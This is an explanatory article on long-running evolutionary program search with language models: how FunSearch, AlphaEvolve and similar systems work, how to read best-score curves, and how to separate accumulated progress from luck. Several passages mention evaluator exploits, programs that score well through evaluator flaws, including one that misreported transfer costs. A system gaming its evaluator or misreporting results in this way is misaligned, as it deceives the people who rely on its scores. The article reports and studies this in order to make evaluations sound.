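# Progress Curves of Long-Running Evolutionary Program Search with Language Models

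## How a language model is used to evolve programs

Evolutionary program search improves computer programs by repeated trial and selection. A language model rewrites an existing program, a separate piece of code scores the new version, and the system builds on the versions that score well. In genetic programming, which predates language models, researchers had to design the allowed changes by hand for each problem. But a model trained on large amounts of human code can propose sensible changes without that work. Google DeepMind published a system of this kind, FunSearch, in 2023 and a successor, AlphaEvolve, in 2025. Open-source systems such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve work in much the same way.

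A single search may make anywhere from about a hundred to around a million requests to the model. Does the score keep rising throughout, level off, or move in steps? What can we learn from the shape of the curve about how far selection has moved the programs from what the model would write if simply asked for a good one? If selection can move outputs far from a model's ordinary behaviour, it can presumably also produce outputs that nobody intended.

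### The loop

The user supplies a starting program and an *evaluator*, which is ordinary code that runs a program and returns a score. The starting program can be very crude. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) started FunSearch's search for cap sets (large collections of points with no three on a line) from a function that returned the same constant for every input. The starting program does have to run, though, and Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* rules out incomplete code as input to the commercial version. Google Cloud provides the models, the store of programs and the software that builds prompts, but the customer still writes the evaluator.

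The system then repeats a short cycle, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, set out in six lines of pseudo-code:

1. Draw a *parent* from the store of earlier programs. This is the program the model has to improve. A few other programs come along as inspiration.
2. Build a prompt from these programs, their scores and the description of the task.
3. Send the prompt to the *base model*, the language model that does the writing.
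4. Apply the model's edits to the parent. The result is a *candidate*.
5. Run the evaluator on the candidate.
6. Put the candidate and its score into the store, and go back to step 1.

Systems differ most visibly in their prompts. FunSearch gives the model two earlier versions of one short function, the worse named version 0 and the better version 1, followed by the empty header of a version 2 for the model to complete. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that two examples worked better than one, and that more than two added little. AlphaEvolve works on whole files, and its prompts can include written instructions, test results and relevant papers. It usually has the model write edits, each quoting a section of the parent program and giving the code to replace it. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system divides this work between two models, a fast one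 to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce occasional better ones.

In the standard version of this loop, the base model's weights stay frozen. Anything the search accumulates is kept in the store of programs and reaches the model only through the prompt. A few newer systems also train the model during the search. Selection depends only on the score, so a candidate that scores highly through a flaw in the evaluator, without doing the intended task, is kept just as a real improvement would be. Such a candidate is called an *evaluator exploit*.

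### Three rounds on a small task

A common test problem for this loop is to place 26 circles inside a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025, *ShinkaEvolve*). Google reported a sum of 2.635 for AlphaEvolve, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEvolve*.

The three rounds below are invented. The scores of programs A and B follow from simple geometry, and those of C and D are made up.

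| Round | Parent | New program | Score | Best so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | A: cuts the square into 6 × 6 cells and puts equal circles in 26 of them | 2.167 | 2.167 |
| 1 | A | B: lays out 25 equal circles in a 5 × 5 grid and squeezes a tiny one into a gap | 2.541 | 2.541 |
| 2 | A | C: drops the grid, scatters 26 centres and grows each circle until it touches something | 2.480 | 2.541 |
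| 3 | C | D: starts like C, then nudges the centres many times and keeps the nudges that help | 2.598 | 2.598 |

In round 2 the system goes back to A, although B scores higher, and produces C, which scores lower than B. The best score doesn't change. But C contains an idea that the grid programs lack, and in round 3 that idea leads to D, which beats B. The *lineage* of D, its chain of parents back to the start, is A, C, D. It does not include B, even though B held the record for two rounds.

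A system that always rewrote its best program would have spent rounds 2 and 3 on B, and might have found something just as good. The detour succeeds by design in this example, but most detours in real searches fail. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 recorded searches and found that most of the effort went into branches that contributed nothing to the final best program.

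### Greedy selection, islands and archives

*Greedy selection*, or hill climbing, always takes the current best program as the parent. The search may then settle on an early high scorer and never explore alternatives, so most systems sometimes choose other programs. One option in ShinkaEvolve ranks the programs by score and chooses the program at rank *r* with probability proportional to 1/*r*^α. With α = 0, every program is equally likely to be chosen, and as α grows, the rule approaches greedy selection. With α = 1 and three programs, the probabilities are about 55, 27 and 18 per cent.

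*Islands* split the store into separate populations. A child stays on its parent's island, so a strong program on one island cannot crowd out a different approach on another. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, then restarts each one from the best program of a randomly chosen surviving island. Romera-Paredes and colleagues compare the islands to several smaller experiments, some of which get stuck among programs that no small change improves. Other systems copy good programs between islands instead. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) gives typical settings: five islands with up to 25 programs among them, a 70 per cent chance of taking the island's best program as the parent, and a 30 per cent chance of exploring.

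An *archive* is another way to protect variety. The usual design, MAP-Elites, sorts programs into the cells of a grid by their characteristics and keeps the best one in each cell. In *RankEvolve* (2026), a system for evolving search-engine algorithms, one axis of the grid is the length of the code and the other is how much its text differs from the rest of the population. Program C would probably survive in such a grid because it looks nothing like B, so the two would be in different cells and wouldn't compete. AlphaEvolve's store of programs draws on both islands and MAP-Elites, but its designers give no further details, as *ThetaEvolve* (2025) points out. OpenEvolve's version is one reconstruction of it.

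More elaborate ways of selecting and keeping programs can improve results. Lange and colleagues compared two ways of choosing parents on circle packing, greedy selection and a weighted draw that favours high scorers with few offspring. Greedy selection started well but soon levelled off, while the weighted draw kept improving. In tests of another open-source system, *CodeEvolve* (2025), only the versions with a MAP-Elites archive passed AlphaEvolve's results; a population that simply kept its highest scorers did not.

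In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) broke systems of this type into their components and tested 30 variants on 12 pairings of a model with a mathematical problem, with equal numbers of requests within each pairing. No variant was reliably best. The full OpenEvolve-style designs generally did worse than simpler ones, and drawing parents from a larger set of top programs brought no significant gain over greedy selection. Occasionally drawing from the whole history helped on some pairings and hurt on others. These results deserve more weight than the comparisons that favour archives, because Gupta and colleagues repeated the greedy baseline 30 or 100 times per pairing, while they say earlier work commonly used three runs. Their study covers only three problems and models of at most 120 billion parameters, so archives may still help with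 stronger models or on rougher problems. But the claim in *RankEvolve* that always picking the best candidate would quickly stagnate the search looks too strong as a general rule.

### A thousand generations or a thousand calls

Papers measure the length of a search in several units that are easy to confuse. A *run* is one complete search from a starting program. Independent runs share no candidates. A *call* is one request to the language model, which usually yields one candidate. An *iteration* is one pass through the loop of selecting, rewriting and scoring, with one or more calls. A *generation* is a batch of candidates whose parents come from earlier batches.

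According to *GAE* (2026), a generation in OpenEvolve consists of one parent, one prompt and one child, so a thousand generations take a thousand model calls. In their greedy baseline with small models, Gupta and colleagues had the model write 16 children from each parent before choosing the next parent, so a thousand generations would take 16,000 calls.

A search budget is split between *depth*, the number of successive rounds, and *breadth*, the number of candidates or runs made side by side. With *N* children per round and *T* rounds, the budget is *B* = *N* × *T*. Gupta and colleagues used 1,600 calls per run, with 16 children in each of 100 rounds. The same budget would also allow 1,600 rounds of one child each, or a single round of 1,600 children. The single-round version is called *best-of-N*. It draws many candidates from the same prompt and keeps the best, without feeding any results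 into later prompts.

Real logs don't match the formula exactly. Pelleriti and colleagues studied 121 runs of 100 iterations each. These 12,100 iterations took 18,400 calls and produced 10,672 distinct programs, or about 1.5 calls and 0.9 new programs per iteration. Some calls produce nothing new to score. ShinkaEvolve, for instance, calls the model again when an edit is invalid, and sometimes calls a model only to judge whether a candidate differs enough from the existing ones. The gap between calls and candidates is likely to widen with newer designs such as *AgenticEvolve* (2026), in which an agent runs its own experiments between formal evaluations, so one candidate no longer corresponds to one call. In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, calls and evaluations overlap in time, and "generation" is only loosely defined.

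The best program from a run of many generations may also be only a few successive changes from the starting program. After 100 iterations, the median winning program in Pelleriti and colleagues' data was six steps from the start on mathematical problems and four on competitive programming problems. Novikov and colleagues mention 15 successive changes behind one of AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication programs.

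### The best-so-far score

Number the candidates of a run in the order in which the evaluator scores them, call them *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, with *x*₀ the starting program, and write *f*(*x*) for the score of program *x*. The best-so-far score after *t* candidates is

*M*(*t*) = max *f*(*x*ₛ), taken over all *s* ≤ *t*.

In the circle example, *M* takes the values 2.167, 2.541, 2.541 and 2.598. It cannot fall, because each new value is the larger of the old maximum and the latest score: *M*(*t* + 1) = max(*M*(*t*), *f*(*x*ₜ₊₁)). A bad candidate such as C leaves *M* unchanged. A stretch in which *M* does not rise is a *plateau*, and a single rise that is large compared with the others in the run is a *jump*. When the goal is to minimize a quantity, the usual convention is to flip its sign so that higher is still better.

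The curve therefore doesn't show how good typical candidates are. *M* would stay level for a thousand calls whether the candidates got steadily worse or stayed just below the record.

### Programs that build and programs that search

An evolved program can either build the answer directly, as programs A and B do when they write down a fixed arrangement of circles, or search for it by trying many arrangements when the evaluator runs it and returning the best one. Program D is closer to the second kind.

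*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains why it helps to evolve programs that build a mathematical object. Many elegant objects have short descriptions as code, while the countless mediocre ones often have none, so a search among short programs favours the elegant ones. The approach is slow, however, because a call to a language model takes much longer than checking one arrangement of circles. When checking is fast, brute force can try far more possibilities.

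In AlphaEvolve's *search mode*, each program is a search method with a fixed time budget, such as 100 seconds, and its score is that of the best object it finds in that time. One slow call to the model can thus produce a program that quickly tries millions of constructions. Novikov and colleagues describe budgets of 1,000 seconds. They suspect that search programs suit problems with irregular solutions, while programs that construct an object directly suit those with highly symmetric ones.

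In search mode, each program receives the best construction found so far and tries to improve on it. Early in a run this favours methods that make large gains from a poor construction, and later it favours methods that refine a good one. The final construction often results from several programs run in succession.

This changes what the curve measures, because the score now depends on both the program and the construction it received. The score *f*(*x*) therefore becomes *f*(*x*, *c*), where *c* is the best construction at that moment. Suppose the circle example ran in search mode and the system submitted program D a second time, unchanged. D would start from the arrangement that scored 2.598, nudge the centres for another 100 seconds, and might well reach 2.601. The best-so-far score would then rise even though the model had contributed nothing new. Georgiev and colleagues note that evaluator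 time grows in direct proportion to the number of calls. At 100 seconds each, a thousand calls use about 28 hours of evaluator time. A curve plotted against calls combines the gains from the model's ideas with the gains from this computation.

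## Reading a best-score curve and what chance alone produces

Extra evaluator time can raise a curve without any better ideas from the model. So can luck, which affects every run. Even a search that learned nothing from its own results would produce a rising curve, with long plateaus and the occasional late jump.

In plain best-of-*N* search, the *N* scores are independent draws from one fixed distribution. *Don't gamble, GAMBLe* (Ellis and Castro, 2026) treats this as the limiting case of evolutionary program search, in which gains come only from drawing more candidates. If one draw beats a given score with probability *p*, at least one of *N* draws beats it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. A run of 1,000 draws therefore has a 63 per cent chance of beating a score that only one candidate in a thousand beats.

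### Records among independent draws

A *record* is a draw that exceeds every draw before it, so each record is a step up in the best-so-far curve. Draw number *k* is a record if it is the largest of the first *k*. With independent draws from one distribution, each of the *k* is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance is 1/*k*. The first draw always counts. The expected number of records in *n* draws is therefore

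1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* ≈ ln *n* + 0.58,

which is about 5.2 for 100 draws and 9.8 for 10,000. A hundred times as many calls buys fewer than five further improvements. Wergen (2012), in *Records in stochastic processes*, gives the same argument with sticks in random order, and the shape of the distribution makes no difference to it as long as ties don't occur.

Plateaus follow from the same reasoning. The best of 2*n* draws is equally likely to fall in either half. If it falls in the first half, no draw in the second half sets a new record, so the chance of a plateau from draw *n* to draw 2*n* is one half, however large *n* is. More generally, the chance of a plateau from draw *n* to draw *m* is *n*/*m*. On average, one in ten runs of 10,000 calls would find its best program in the first 1,000 calls and stay level for the other 9,000. Another one in ten would find it in the last 1,000,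 which might look like a breakthrough after long effort.

After a record at draw *n*, the chance of another reaches 50% only by about draw 2*n*. The average wait is infinite, as Wergen notes, because very long waits are common enough to dominate the average.

### How far the maximum climbs

The height of the steps depends on the upper tail of the score distribution, or how quickly candidates become rarer as scores rise. The largest of *n* draws usually lies near the score that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/*n* (Sabhapandit, 2019, *Extremes and Records*).

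With an exponential tail, a draw exceeds *x* with probability e^(−*x*). This probability equals 1/*n* at *x* = ln *n*, so the best of *n* draws is typically about ln *n*. Each tenfold increase in calls therefore adds about 2.3 units to the best score. Each record beats the previous one by one unit on average, no matter how late it comes. A normal distribution has a thinner tail, so its maximum grows more slowly, roughly as √(2 ln *n*).

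Many tasks have a ceiling, such as the best possible packing of circles. Suppose the chance of landing within ε of the ceiling is *c*ε^α for small ε. Setting *c*ε^α = 1/*n* gives

ε = (*cn*)^(−1/α),

so the score gap shrinks as a power of *n*. Halving the gap takes 2^α times as many draws. The table sets *c* = 1.

| Draws | Expected records | Standard deviation | Typical gap, α = 1 | Typical gap, α = 4 |
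|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 1.9 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 2.4 | 0.001 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 2.9 | 0.0001 | 0.10 |

Geometry can produce such a tail, for example when a search guesses points at random in a *d*-dimensional ball around a smooth optimum. Near the optimum the loss grows with the square of the distance, so a guess within ε of the best value must lie within a distance proportional to √ε. A ball of that radius has a volume proportional to ε^(*d*/2), so α = *d*/2. *Asymptotic convergence rates for averaging strategies* (2021) proves that the expected gap in this setting is at most a constant times *n*^(−2/*d*). In 20 dimensions, halving the gap would take about a thousand times as many guesses. Pure random search still converges to the optimum under quite weak conditions, according to *Derivative-free optimization methods* (2019).

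So a power law in the score gap doesn't by itself show that a search builds on its earlier gains, because independent draws also produce a straight line on a log-log plot when the scores have this kind of ceiling. The fitted exponent would be more informative if it were compared with the exponent for independent draws from the same model on the same task.

### What accumulation would add

Wergen also reviews a model in which the average of the draws rises by a fixed amount *c* at every step. The chance of a record then settles at a constant level instead of falling as 1/*n*. For the Gumbel distribution, that level is 1 − e^(−*c*). With *c* = 0.1, about one draw in ten sets a record, so 1,000 draws produce nearly 100 records, compared with 7.5 without the rise.

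One way to test whether the draws are independent is to count the records and compare the count with the harmonic sum. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) does this for financial returns and finds that record gains came more than 2.5 standard deviations faster than independence predicts, while record losses did not. *Exact record and order statistics of random walks via first-passage ideas* (2013) shows that the count is close to normally distributed for large *n*. In a run of 100 candidates, nine or more records would be a sign that the draws are not independent.

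The test takes little work, but it is easy to misread. Ties lower the record count, and they are common. Ellis and Castro found 53 programs with the same score in a single run. A search that makes tiny adjustments to its parent programs can set dozens of records while barely improving the score. AlphaEvolve's search mode also raises the count, because each program starts from the best construction so far. A count close to what chance predicts doesn't rule out accumulation, because a few large steps may each depend on the one before.

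### Averages, axes and lucky runs

In a run of 1,000 independent draws, the best score improves about 6.5 times on average after the first draw. The average of 40 such runs has about 260 small steps, so it looks like smooth, steady progress, even though no single run improves that way. Averaging can also hide distinct outcomes. Ellis and Castro ran searches on a packing puzzle in which final scores clustered at 44 and 72, and they point out that the mean of 58 describes no actual run. If some runs jumped from the lower level to the upper one at different times, their average would climb gradually.

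The scale of the horizontal axis also affects how the curve looks. Independent draws produce about 0.7 new records per doubling of *n*, both early and late in the run. On a linear axis, most of the steps crowd together at the left and the search seems to stop improving, while on a logarithmic axis the same steps arrive at an even rate and the search seems likely to keep improving.

Stretching the vertical axis can make small gains look large. One benchmark task asks for a schedule of database transactions and scores it as 10⁶/(1 + *m*), where *m* is the time the schedule takes. Cutting *m* from 227 to 200 adds about 590 points, while an equal cut from 73 to 46 adds about 7,760. Plotting the gap between the score and a ceiling on a log axis also magnifies small gains near the ceiling, where the choice of ceiling matters too. For the 26-circle problem, *Simple Baselines are Competitive with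 Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) lists 2.63586 for AlphaEvolve and 2.63598 for ShinkaEvolve. A run that ended at 2.6358 would be three times as far from the second figure as from the first. The number and timing of the records don't change under any such rescaling, which is a good reason to report them.

When the evaluator is noisy, the curve can rise even if every candidate is equally good, because the system keeps whichever one had the luckiest evaluation. Gideoni and colleagues examined searches for "scaffolds", programs that organize several model calls to answer competition mathematics questions. The searches evaluated each scaffold three times on 30 questions. All the scaffolds found by search lost more than 10 percentage points on a fresh set of questions, while simple majority voting lost about 5. Their original scores also fell when Gideoni and colleagues evaluated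 them ten times. They estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a score to half a point would take more than 60 evaluations per question. That implies a standard deviation of a little over 2 points with three evaluations, enough to make the best of 50 equally good scaffolds look about 5 points better than it is.

Reporting only the best run adds another source of luck. If calls are independent draws, the best of 40 runs of 200 calls is the best of 8,000 calls, but a plot of the winning run shows only 200. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in real searches. They ran OpenEvolve, EvoX (which changes its own selection rule during the search) and AdaEvolve (which adapts its search when progress stalls) 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 iterations per run, and calculated the expected best score for every number of runs. On Cloudcast,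 a task about sending data cheaply between cloud regions, EvoX came last of the three with one run and first with the best of 40. Taking the best of many runs favours a strategy whose results vary widely, even if its typical run is poor. Papers in this field usually report one to three runs, according to Oved and colleagues, so their rankings may only reflect luck. To keep exceptional runs from setting the trend, the group also redrew the curves without each strategy's best run, or best two on the scheduling task.

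Their data also allow a check on independence. If nothing accumulated during a run, it would make no difference whether a given number of candidates came from a few long runs or many short ones. With a tenth of the full budget on PRISM, a task about scheduling work for language-model servers, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. That looks like accumulation in EvoX and early stagnation in OpenEvolve. But their average single-run scores differ by less than 0.1 per cent on this task, so the difference in their best splits may be mostly noise.

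### Counting tokens instead of candidates

Even with many runs and proper averages, a comparison can mislead if one search uses more tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write, on each candidate. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, an October 2026 paper from the same group, addresses this problem. An evolutionary prompt contains the parent and part of the archive, and both tend to grow during a run, so later candidates use more tokens. Plotting the score against tokens instead of candidates therefore stretches the later part of the curve and makes any plateau there look longer.

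The study uses 600 logged runs, 40 for each pairing of five tasks with three strategies. Each run had 200 iterations and used gpt-5-mini. For every program, Oved and colleagues added up the tokens in all the calls before it, including retries and the extra calls some strategies make to guide the search. For the control, the model wrote 8,000 programs per task, each independently and using only the task description. The researchers also reran suspicious programs and removed those that had exploited the evaluator.

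Each candidate used about 23,000 tokens on average with OpenEvolve, 27,000 with EvoX and 34,000 with AdaEvolve, while an independent program used 4,000 to 6,000. Earlier comparisons at equal numbers of candidates had therefore given evolution nearly six times as many tokens as the control. The table below gives the evolutionary score divided by the control's score on two of the tasks. The Heilbronn task is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

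| Task | Strategy | Equal candidates | Equal calls | Equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | EvoX | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| Heilbronn | AdaEvolve | 1.32 | 1.29 | 1.23 |
| Heilbronn | OpenEvolve | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.27 |
| Cloudcast | AdaEvolve | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| Cloudcast | EvoX | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Cloudcast | OpenEvolve | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

On Heilbronn, AdaEvolve is ahead of OpenEvolve when the two are compared at the same number of candidates, but behind it at the same number of tokens. On Cloudcast, switching from candidates to tokens moves OpenEvolve from slightly above the control to slightly below it. Evolution won by 5 per cent or less in 12 of the 15 pairings, and the three larger margins were all on Heilbronn. Counting calls made little difference, because later calls are also longer.

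There is a strong case for reporting tokens, but the changes in ranking are uncertain. On Heilbronn, the 95 per cent interval for AdaEvolve (1.19 to 1.30) lies inside the one for OpenEvolve (1.17 to 1.34). When Oved and colleagues repeated the task with Claude Haiku 4.5, AdaEvolve stayed first on both axes. On Cloudcast, the interval for OpenEvolve includes a tie with the control. The audit also weakens the evidence for the earlier reversal on Cloudcast, because the best-scoring program in the EvoX runs had misreported its transfer costs.

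The claim that evolution's advantage "largely vanishes" also depends on the vertical axis. EvoX's best circle packing scored about 2.636, so a ratio of 1.04 puts independent sampling near 2.53. That is roughly the score of program B in the invented example, a plain grid with one small circle squeezed in. On this task, 4 per cent is most of the distance between a simple idea and the best known result. Independent sampling had stopped improving at that score, while evolution was still rising when the comparison ended, after only about a fifth of evolution's logged candidates. With a third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution beat independent sampling by more than 50 per cent on Cloudcast even at equal tokens.

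Token counts also leave out the cost of the evaluator's computation. Providers tend to charge less for prompt tokens than for tokens the model writes, so the difference in dollars is probably smaller than sixfold.

### Separating accumulation from luck

The most direct test is a best-of-N control with the same model, evaluator and budget. To avoid repeating the control for every budget, Gideoni and colleagues drew one large pool of independent programs per problem and used it to calculate the chance of reaching a target score at each budget. If *c* of the *n* programs in the pool reach the target, the chance that *k* programs picked at random from the pool include at least one of them is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*.

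*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) compares best-score curves for evolution and prompting alone on programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity. Each method had ten runs of 64 candidates. Evolution used 16 candidates per run to get started and the rest in 12 rounds of four. Prompting alone gained little after the first draws, while evolution kept improving. The flattening under prompting alone is expected, because 64 independent draws produce an average of 4.7 records (new best scores), 3.4 of them in the first 16 draws. Evolution's continued rise is therefore more informative. The budgets were matched by candidates, not tokens, but even six times as many independent draws would add fewer than two records on average.

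The label "Best-of-N" needs checking, though. Ellis and Castro use it for a method that shows the model earlier programs and their scores, which makes it a greedy search, so it can't serve as this control.

Beating a true control shows that feedback changes what the model writes, but a single good example in the prompt might produce that effect without a long chain of improvements. Lineage records can help distinguish these explanations. If parents made no difference, children of strong parents would score no better than children of weak ones produced at the same stage of the run. Lineage length is much weaker evidence, because the system logs a parent even when the model makes no use of it. If the system picked each candidate's parent at random from all earlier programs, the hundredth program would be about 5.2 steps from the start on average. The winning programs that Pelleriti and colleagues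 traced were typically four to six steps from the start.

Researchers can test whether a particular jump built on earlier gains by replaying the search. They restart it many times from the program just before the jump and equally often from the starting program, giving every run the same number of model calls. If runs from the later program often reach the higher score and runs from the starting program rarely do, the earlier gains made the jump more likely.

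## What FunSearch and AlphaEvolve reported about their own runs

The FunSearch and AlphaEvolve papers both report tests of their systems without evolution, which is close to the best-of-N control. But they focus mainly on the best results. Their information about progress during a run is scattered across a supplement, some *ablations* (tests that rerun a system with one part switched off) and remarks on individual problems.

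### How often FunSearch succeeded

FunSearch's best-known result is a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, a record at the time. According to the supplement by Romera-Paredes and colleagues, only 4 of 140 experiments found one. With so few successes, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 7 per cent. At the observed rate of one in 35, it would take 24 runs to have an even chance of at least one success. A typical run therefore ended below the published result, and the curve of a successful run would be a poor guide to what to expect.

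The supplement gives the final sizes of the 140 cap sets, but not when the four best runs reached 512. Longer runs might have succeeded more often if those four got there late, but if they got there early, the other 136 had probably converged on weaker approaches and more calls might not have helped much.

Success was much more common on other tasks than on cap sets, where runs rarely reached the record size. *Admissible sets* are collections of vectors that mathematicians use to derive lower bounds on the size of high-dimensional cap sets. Three of five runs found a complete admissible set with 12 coordinates, and two of five found one with 15. All 15 runs on admissible sets improved the previous lower bound. On bin packing, where a program must fit arriving items into as few bins as possible, all ten runs beat the two standard rules. Their programs used 0.44 per cent more bins than necessary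 on average, compared with 3.90 per cent for the better rule. Success rates thus depend heavily on the threshold used, which was a simple rule for bin packing and the record size for cap sets.

Finding the 15-coordinate set took about two million programs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that a run of this size takes two days on 15 copies of an open-source model and 160 parallel evaluators, and costs $800 to $1,400. If the cap-set runs cost about the same, each 512-point set would cost roughly $28,000 to $49,000.

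### FunSearch without evolution

The 15-coordinate task also has a best-of-N control, in which the model wrote up to 2.5 million programs from the initial prompt alone. Unequal token use is less of a concern than in newer systems because FunSearch's prompts are short.

Two of the five runs with the full FunSearch system found the complete set, and none of the five runs without evolution did. This difference could easily be luck. If two of the ten runs were going to succeed whatever the method, both would be FunSearch runs 22 per cent of the time. The averaged curves are better evidence because they use the size of every run's best set. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that the full system had the highest average, and they single out evolution and the fixed program skeleton as critical. The skeleton leaves the model only one function to write. Runs without evolution had little chance of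 catching up late, since independent draws set only 0.9 new records on average between the millionth and the 2.5-millionth program.

Removing other components reduced performance less. A version with a single island found large sets in all five runs but never a complete one. Showing the model one earlier program instead of two still produced a complete set in one of five runs.

The longest searches in the supplement didn't use a language model. Romera-Paredes and colleagues replaced it with random code changes from a hand-made list and let this version generate more than 50 million programs, about 20 times as many as the runs with a language model. Every run levelled off at least 240 vectors short of the complete set of 3,003. Even with selection still operating, the extra programs did not make up for weaker proposals.

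### AlphaEvolve's ablation curves

For AlphaEvolve, Novikov and colleagues plotted the score against the share of the compute budget used on two tasks. One was finding ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. The other was the kissing number problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. They ran each version of the system three times and averaged the curves over all the targets in a task.

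Novikov and colleagues tested versions of AlphaEvolve with components removed or restricted. One version had no evolution and gave the model the same initial program every time. Another removed problem-specific context, such as background explanations, from the prompt. On matrix multiplication, they also tried using only a small model, switching off prompt evolution, and letting the system change only the loss function instead of the whole file. All of these changes made the results worse, and they call each component's contribution significant. Some of AlphaEvolve's performance therefore comes from what people put in the prompt and some from building on earlier programs.

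The curves are less useful for judging how progress unfolds. A fraction of a compute budget can't be converted into a number of calls, and averaging over several targets and three runs tends to hide any sudden jumps. Novikov and colleagues do not say whether the full system was still improving when the budget ran out. An averaged curve couldn't show this either, because one late gain on one target is enough to make it rise at the end.

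It is also not entirely clear what the version without evolution lost. Novikov and colleagues say only that the model kept receiving the initial program. If the kissing number runs used search mode, this version may also have lost the best construction so far. In that case, better programs would explain only part of the difference between the curves.

### Threads and model prices

The most heavily repeated AlphaEvolve experiments come from Georgiev and colleagues, who used an autocorrelation inequality as a test case. The task is to choose a non-negative function on a short interval so that its convolution with itself has the lowest possible peak for a given area. This convolution measures how much the function overlaps with a reversed copy as the copy slides past. AlphaEvolve eventually lowered the best published value from 1.5099 to 1.5032.

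In the first experiment, Georgiev and colleagues varied the number of *threads*, parallel workers that make their own calls to the model but share their best constructions. They averaged 100 runs with 2 threads, 40 runs with 5 threads, 20 runs with 10 threads and 10 runs with 20 threads. The 20-thread average is therefore the least certain, with about three times the random error of the 2-thread average if single runs vary equally in all settings.

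Runs with 20 threads beat the published value much sooner than runs with 2, but they made more calls in total to get there. If calls were independent draws, the average number needed would be the same for any number of threads, and 20 threads would finish ten times as fast as 2. The extra calls suggest that a call benefits from the results of earlier ones. With 20 threads, each call starts without the results of up to 19 others still in progress.

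This is fairly weak evidence of accumulation, however. Georgiev and colleagues describe the results as noisy. If a run needs only a few dozen calls, calls still in progress at the end could account for much of the difference. Because the runs used search mode, later calls may also have benefited from a better construction rather than from better programs.

The second experiment compared 50 runs using a cheap model with 20 using an expensive one. The expensive model cost about 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, so it would cost roughly 7 to 15 times less if the two models read and wrote similar amounts of text per call. It would also use twice as much evaluator time. On this problem, the most economical way to beat the published value was to run the cheapest model many times, for a total of a few dollars.

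On a harder problem, finding Nikodym sets (a type of point set in finite-field geometry), the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Georgiev and colleagues add that the difference in the number of calls between models tends to exceed a factor of two on more difficult problems. They also saw runs that used only expensive models do worse than runs that occasionally called a cheap one, and they suggest that the weaker model adds variety. They give no figures for this effect.

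### Problems solved almost at once

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, including several with known answers. On the Hausdorff–Young inequality, where the optimum is the bell-shaped Gaussian function, the system proposed a Gaussian immediately or after one or two iterations. It needed at most two iterations on a special case of the Gagliardo–Nirenberg inequality. A best-so-far curve for such a run would jump to the optimum and then stay flat.

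Selection contributes very little to a run like that. Georgiev and colleagues attribute the speed to the model recognizing the scoring function and recalling the relevant result. A steep start to a curve can therefore come from the model's training alone.

Hiding the name of a problem doesn't necessarily prevent AlphaEvolve from quickly finding a known solution. The aim of the block-stacking problem is to make a pile of blocks lean as far as possible over the edge of a table. The researchers obscured the context and supplied a scoring function with no reference to blocks or tables. AlphaEvolve still found the correct general solution after one or two iterations, and in the next one the model rewrote it using harmonic numbers, as in the textbook formula.

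The sequence of steps was slightly longer for Young's convolution inequality. The system consistently began with two standard Gaussians, then added adjustable parameters, and finally wrote a loop to tune them. Each step built on the previous one, but the last relied on ordinary numerical optimization.

The best constant in the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality is also known, about 1.5675, but here the model didn't seem to connect the scoring function with the literature. In search mode the system reached 1.5080. When Georgiev and colleagues asked for a general construction instead, it quickly reached 1.5 and stopped improving. After they gave it hints, it reached about 1.533.

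### Where the search stopped short

In several other cases from the same collection, the first result was well below what turned out to be possible. The table lists some whose results changed after a hint or a longer run.

| Problem | First result | Later result | What changed | Known limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős discrepancy: longest balanced sequence of +1s and −1s | 200 | 380 | hint | 1,160 |
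| Difference bases: lower is better | no improvement on 2.6571 | 2.6390 | code for a known construction | 2.434 |
| A second autocorrelation inequality: higher is better | 0.8962 | 0.961 | longer run | 1 |
| Sums and differences of integer sets: higher is better | 1.1479 | 1.1584 | longer run | 1.25 |

In the discrepancy problem, progress slowed at a length of about 200. Georgiev and colleagues then started a new experiment and advised the system to try sequences with a multiplicative structure. This experiment reached 380 in the same amount of time. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms, so the first slowdown was not caused by the problem's limit, and extending the curve would have given a wrong estimate of that limit.

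A hint can help without containing a method. On one version of the Nikodym problem, the researchers told the system only that a construction of a certain size was possible. It immediately found better constructions than before and eventually reached that size.

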